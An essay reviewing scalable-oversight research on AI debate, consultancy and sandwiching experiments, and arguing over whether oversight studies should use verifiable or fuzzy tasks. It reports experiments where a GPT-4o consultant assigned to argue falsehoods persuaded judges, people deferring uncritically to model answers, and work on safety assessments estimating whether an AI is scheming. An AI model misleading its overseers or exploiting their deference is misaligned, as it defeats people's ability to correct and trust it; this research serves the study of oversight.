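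Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from existing answer keys rather than asking specialists, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliable real specialists would be. Even a small error rate would distort the accuracy estimate. Suppose the model's true accuracy on four-option questions is 70%, and the specialist rules out the correct answer 5% of the time. The model then picks the ruled-out option 13% of the time (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 70%), and the formula gives an accuracy of 61%.

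The researchers, rather than the specialists, should also choose which option to ask about. If specialists could rule out any option, they might always choose the most obviously wrong one. A model that never picks such options would then get an estimated accuracy of 100%, however often it was wrong.

The method works without anyone knowing the right answer, but only if each question has exactly one. Suppose two of the four options are right and the model picks one of them 70% of the time. The other 30% is split between two wrong options, so the model picks the ruled-out one 15% of the time, and the formula gives 55% instead of 70%. With R right options, the correct formula is 1 − (K − R)m, which researchers could use if they knew R.

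Experimenters can get some idea of R from how often specialists say yes. With four options and one right answer, a randomly chosen specialist should say yes 25% of the time. If specialists say yes 40% of the time, then probably some questions have more than one right answer, the specialists' fields overlap, or some specialists too readily say a case belongs to their field.

Yin and colleagues think their method could extend to some questions that look open-ended. When a large online service breaks down, for example, the engineers responsible for each part can often say the fault isn't in their part. But Yin and colleagues acknowledge that ruling options out may make no sense when nobody can turn the question into a list of options. One example would be asking which of two good essays is better, because a specialist who says neither is wrong has ruled nothing out.

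## Should oversight research keep to tasks with verifiable answers?

Researchers can test oversight without an answer key, but most still choose verifiable tasks, whose correct answers they can establish when they run the experiment. This is reasonable because an overseer who changes their mind after talking to an AI may have learned something or fallen for a bad argument, and researchers who don't know the answer can't easily tell which. But much of the AI work that people will most need to supervise has no answer that anyone can look up, so a method that passes every test on verifiable tasks could still fail there.

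### Persuasion can pass for improvement

Carro and colleagues avoided subjective questions in their 2026 debate experiments because a judge who changes their mind doesn't necessarily judge better. The judges' verdicts might then be no more useful for training AI models to be honest.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* shows how misleading a count of changed minds can be. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. These judges assessed claims before and after either a debate or a consultancy, with GPT-4o arguing in both. The table shows how many of their answers were correct across 448 sessions of each method.

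| Judges | Before and after debate (%) | Before and after consultancy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Judges changed their answers more often in a consultancy (38% of sessions for mainstream judges and 35% for sceptics) than in a debate (24% and 28%). But the consultant was persuasive whether or not it was right. Judges switched 75% of the time when they had started out wrong and it argued for the truth, and 51% of the time when they had started out right and it argued for a falsehood. Without an answer key, researchers might have concluded from the higher rate of switching that people learn more from consultancy.

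Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy in final accuracy may be somewhat inflated. The researchers picked the 51 debate judges from people who had already done the consultancies, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Before seeing any arguments, these judges were hardly more accurate than the consultancy group, but they may have been better at weighing the arguments.

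Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 human participants. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but the low starting point exaggerates the improvement. Each question had two options, so the debate group would probably have risen to about 50% by ignoring the debate and guessing at random. The final scores differ by 9 points. The percentages imply 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, and with groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

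Agreement can be as misleading a measure of success as changed minds. In another experiment from the same study, three copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then reached a joint verdict through discussion. The researchers had told some copies to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. In panels where two of the three started from the true belief, the majority was right 93% of the time after the debate, but the joint verdict was right only 82% of the time. Anyone who measured success by agreement would have concluded that the discussion helped.

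Research limited to verifiable answers can still cover politically contested subjects. Carro and colleagues note that people tend to hold strong beliefs on polarised topics, which often lack an objective answer, but the COVID-19 study found many exceptions. Scientists can measure whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, even though the question divides people politically. Aerosol measurements can't settle whether a city should require masks on buses, because that also depends on how much weight people give to personal freedom.

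### Where the requirement comes from

Carro and colleagues cite the COVID-19 study as another that required verifiable claims. That study, in turn, took most of its selection criteria from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which lists nine things to look for in a task for debate experiments:

1. The researchers know the true answer.
2. False answers are plausible.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
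4. A complete proof of the answer would be too long for the debate.
5. The judge can check some of the facts.
6. Nothing in a debater's manner gives away a lie.
7. There are enough questions and people for statistically significant results.
8. The task tests a known bias (optional).
9. The task is realistic (ideally).

Irving and Askell hoped that people would eventually use debate where there is no other source of truth, because where one exists, developers can train a model on it directly. They required a known answer only to measure an experiment's success. They planned to begin with simple, verifiable subjects and then move on to more complex questions that involve values. Seven years later, most debate experiments are still at the first stage, though the 2025 study in which AI models argued for and against their own beliefs is an exception.

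In one of the simplest tasks, a prototype from "AI Safety via Debate", two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about which it is. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater can reveal a single pixel at the end. In informal games, the honest player usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. The task meets most of the criteria, but it has little in common with supervising scientific research.

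The authors were also willing to relax the first criterion. They thought an answer that experts agree on would be good enough, even though it only approximates the truth. In one trial, the debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer could solve a certain class of logic problems, a question nobody had settled with a proof. Both debaters privately held the same view, and one argued against it. All the judges worked out who was lying, but strictly speaking, they had identified the debater who argued against the view of the experts in the room.

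The criterion that facts be checkable means something different in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* than it did for Irving and Askell. They wanted the judge to be able to check some facts during the debate, because oversight isn't possible if the judge has nothing to go on. In the later study, which used claims about COVID-19, a claim had to contain facts that somebody could verify with reliable sources. This makes it possible to score the judges' answers, but the judges themselves had no access to the scientific articles and had to rely on what the debaters told them.

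Selecting for verifiability also changes which claims end up in a study. Before reviewing the COVID-19 claims by hand, the researchers had a language model screen them and reject any that depend on when someone makes them, refer vaguely to what "people say" or contain terms too broad to verify. This makes the scoring more reliable, but much real misinformation is vague in these ways. Judges who do well on the 121 remaining claims may do worse on the kind the screening removed.

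Researchers who set out to use only verifiable questions can still end up with doubtful ones. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements from reliable sources, but no subject experts checked them. One of their general statements, labelled true, is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. The opposing statement is that nobody has achieved this yet. Which statement is right depends partly on what counts as an organ.

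### Supervising work that nobody can grade

Cotra thought that a task with an easy training signal, such as a program that grades the answers, was probably a poor test of oversight. If a developer can train a model on the grades, the model hardly needs an overseer. Researchers can meet this objection by hiding the grades from everyone in the experiment and using them only to score the result. This works if the task otherwise resembles the work people want to supervise, but tasks with easy grades often don't resemble it.

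Bowkis and colleagues argue for harder tasks, using AI safety research as their example. AI companies may increasingly use AI agents to study whether the next generation of AI is safe. The agents' work would feed into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new AI isn't *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

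Some of the work, such as writing code for an experiment, is what Bowkis and colleagues call *crisp*, and people can check it fairly reliably. But somebody also has to judge what the experiment implies about an AI in situations where nobody can safely test it. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

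Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose a developer thinks a new AI is as likely to be scheming as not, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the AI isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds that the AI isn't scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. If all ten rest on the same assumption and so amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33%. A developer who wrongly treated the papers as independent would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were sound.

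Training can make these mistakes harder to find. If people reward an agent for research they approve of, they discourage the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss. A test on verifiable questions may not reveal this problem, because the errors people miss in a safety assessment may differ from those they miss in a claim about masks. In many fields, later results would expose the errors, as they did with the aether. But a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI is safe may deploy it, and the first sign of the mistake could be a disaster.

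Some people hope that AI models trained on verifiable tasks will also become good at fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this without a way to evaluate the fuzzy work. Good performance on a fuzzy task like writing is weak evidence of this, because people can usually recognise good writing and so can train models on it directly. The same problem affects oversight methods. If researchers test debate only on factual claims, they have to assume that it also helps people judge a safety assessment.

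This is a strong argument against testing only factual claims, but it doesn't show that researchers can do without known answers. If human judgement of safety assessments is systematically flawed, an experiment that uses human judgement to score them will be flawed too. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, writing that most of the experiments they propose need a stand-in task with a known ground truth. Their suggestions include tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in Cotra's original design, and finished research projects whose results came out after the AI's training data ends. With finished projects, the overseer has to make the same kind of difficult judgement as a working scientist, but the researchers already know the results.

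So a question can demand fuzzy judgement from the overseer while the researchers have a verifiable answer to score it against:

| Question for the overseer | Does it take fuzzy judgement? | Can researchers check the answer now? |
|---|---|---|
| Do cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones? | Little | Yes |
| Did this finding hold up when another team repeated the study? | A lot | Yes, if the repeat is finished |
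| Will this new finding hold up? | A lot | Not yet |
| Is this AI safe to deploy? | A lot | No |

Questions like the second seem a better choice for most oversight experiments than either quiz questions or questions that nobody can score. But projects that reached a clear result are easier to find than ones that didn't, so the sample may make research look more conclusive than it is. A finished project may also have reached the wrong answer.

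### High scores without oversight

Verifiable tasks can also make an oversight method look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues suspected that this happened with MMLU, a test of specialist knowledge, in the first sandwiching experiment, because participants may have deferred to the model whenever they didn't know the answer. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

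A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could get someone. Unassisted participants answered 57.2% of the MMLU questions correctly. If they either knew an answer or guessed among the four options, they knew about 43% of the answers. A person who answers those questions and copies the model on the rest would score:

0.43 + 0.57m

Here m is the model's accuracy on the questions the person can't answer. The model alone got 65.6% of all the questions right. If m were only 57%, the combined score would be about 75%, which is what the assisted participants scored.

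This doesn't prove that the participants used the strategy. The same arithmetic roughly fits the scores on QuALITY, the reading test, but there the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues also think the strategy would have been useless on QuALITY, because nobody could read a whole story in five minutes. They say only that deference may explain some of the improvement on MMLU. Still, people could have scored 75% without ever evaluating the model's reasoning.

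The strategy scores higher as models improve. If m rises to 95%, the score rises to 97%, although the person is no better at catching the model's mistakes than before. An experimenter who looked only at the score might conclude that the oversight method works better with stronger models.

Recchia and colleagues found more direct evidence of weak oversight in their main experiment. They had 106 freelancers each answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The freelancers first saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also received a list of AI-generated questions to guide them. That group scored 73% and the other 74%, so neither did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers,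 even when those answers were wrong. A separate group of ten people who had no help from AI also scored 73%.

These results show that accuracy alone is a poor measure of oversight, but they aren't a reason to abandon tasks with known answers. The researchers had to know which answers were wrong to see that people had become more confident in them. Deference to the model would be harder to detect on tasks without known answers. For example, if experts grade the essays that overseers approve, an overseer who approves everything from a good model will get good grades.

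A better remedy is to report overseers' accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. An overseer who always agrees with it scores 75. An overseer who catches 15 of its 25 mistakes but wrongly rejects 15 of its 75 correct answers also scores 75. The second overseer is doing some oversight, and might be far more useful if the mistakes are dangerous and a false alarm requires only a second look.

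In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 people, some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the others on questions where the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated, but an experiment that reported only the overall score would have missed it.

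### Combining the two kinds of task

One compromise is to use verifiable tasks to reject bad methods, then test the remaining methods on fuzzy tasks. Irving and Askell expect supervision to become harder as AI advances, so a method that fails in an easy experiment will probably fail later, but one that succeeds may not keep succeeding.

However, a method can fail because the task doesn't suit it. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges without giving them any false beliefs, most didn't benefit from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%. The researchers think debate may help most when it supplies information that a judge lacks, and these judges already knew most of the answers. It would be premature to reject debate for AI judges on this evidence. Likewise, a method for finding out what a user wants, such as the structured questions about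 websites, is no use in a quiz.

An oversight failure on a verifiable task is more informative if the same mistake would matter in tasks without verifiable answers. Overseers who believe an AI when it cites an invented study about masks will probably also believe it when it cites one in a policy memo.

The second stage of this compromise still needs a measure of success, but a partial measure is sometimes enough. Irving and Askell describe an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers with names that sounded either white or African American. Employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserved a call, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. Researchers could therefore test whether a debate makes overseers treat such pairs more equally. They would need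 other tests too, because an overseer who rejected every applicant would pass this one.

Another option is to pair tasks that differ only in whether researchers can check the answer, but such pairs are hard to construct. For example, the questions of how well masks filter aerosols and whether to require them differ in verifiability, but only the second involves values. If an oversight method helped with the first question but not the second, researchers wouldn't know which difference was responsible.

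Research findings allow a cleaner comparison between tasks with and without known answers. Researchers could collect psychology studies whose replications are finished but unpublished, and similar studies whose replications are still under way. For both groups, non-experts with an AI's help would predict whether each finding will replicate and explain why, and experts who didn't know the results would grade the explanations. For the finished replications, researchers could check whether the oversight method with the best grades also led to the most accurate predictions. If it did, they would have some reason to trust the grades for the unfinished ones, and could run the same check on those when the results came in.

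Such an experiment would have to be large. If debate leads to 70% accuracy and consultancy to 60%, researchers need about 350 independent judgements for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To find out whether the 10-point advantage disappears in the other group of studies, they need about 700 for each method in each group, or 2,800 in total. That is more than three times the number of sessions in the COVID-19 study.

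Carro and colleagues ran a smaller test of transfer, in which judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Both questions had known answers. For example, a judge might read about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, so what judges learned from the debate may have helped them substantially on the second question or not at all.

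The easiest compromise is to keep using verifiable tasks and limit the conclusions to them. Recchia and colleagues do this when they write that their results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". By the same standard, the COVID-19 study shows that debate between two copies of GPT-4o helped Americans assess factual claims about a disease, but not that it would help them assess a safety case for a new AI. Researchers should always limit their conclusions this way, but doing so leaves developers who have to supervise fuzzy work with no evidence about which method to use, even though they will have to choose one.

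### What results would favour each side

The case for keeping to verifiable tasks would be much stronger if oversight methods ranked in the same order on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If debate beat consultancy on factual claims, on predictions about research and on open-ended work that experts later graded, the easier verifiable tests would be enough for most purposes. The case would also be stronger if experts preferred polished essays with serious hidden mistakes to plainer ones without mistakes, because their grades for open-ended work would then be poor evidence of its quality.

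The case for fuzzy tasks would be stronger if oversight methods ranked differently on them than on tasks with verifiable answers. For example, debate might help people spot false facts but make them no better at predicting which findings will hold up, while a method that did poorly on facts helped them weigh the evidence. Researchers who had kept to factual claims would then have picked the wrong method for supervising research. The result would be convincing only if the overseers also did better than they would have by deferring to the model, and if the experts' grades matched the known answers where researchers could compare them.

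If the grades didn't match even there, researchers would have no reliable way to score fuzzy work. They would have to keep to verifiable tasks for now, and developers would have to supervise the rest with methods nobody had tested on it.
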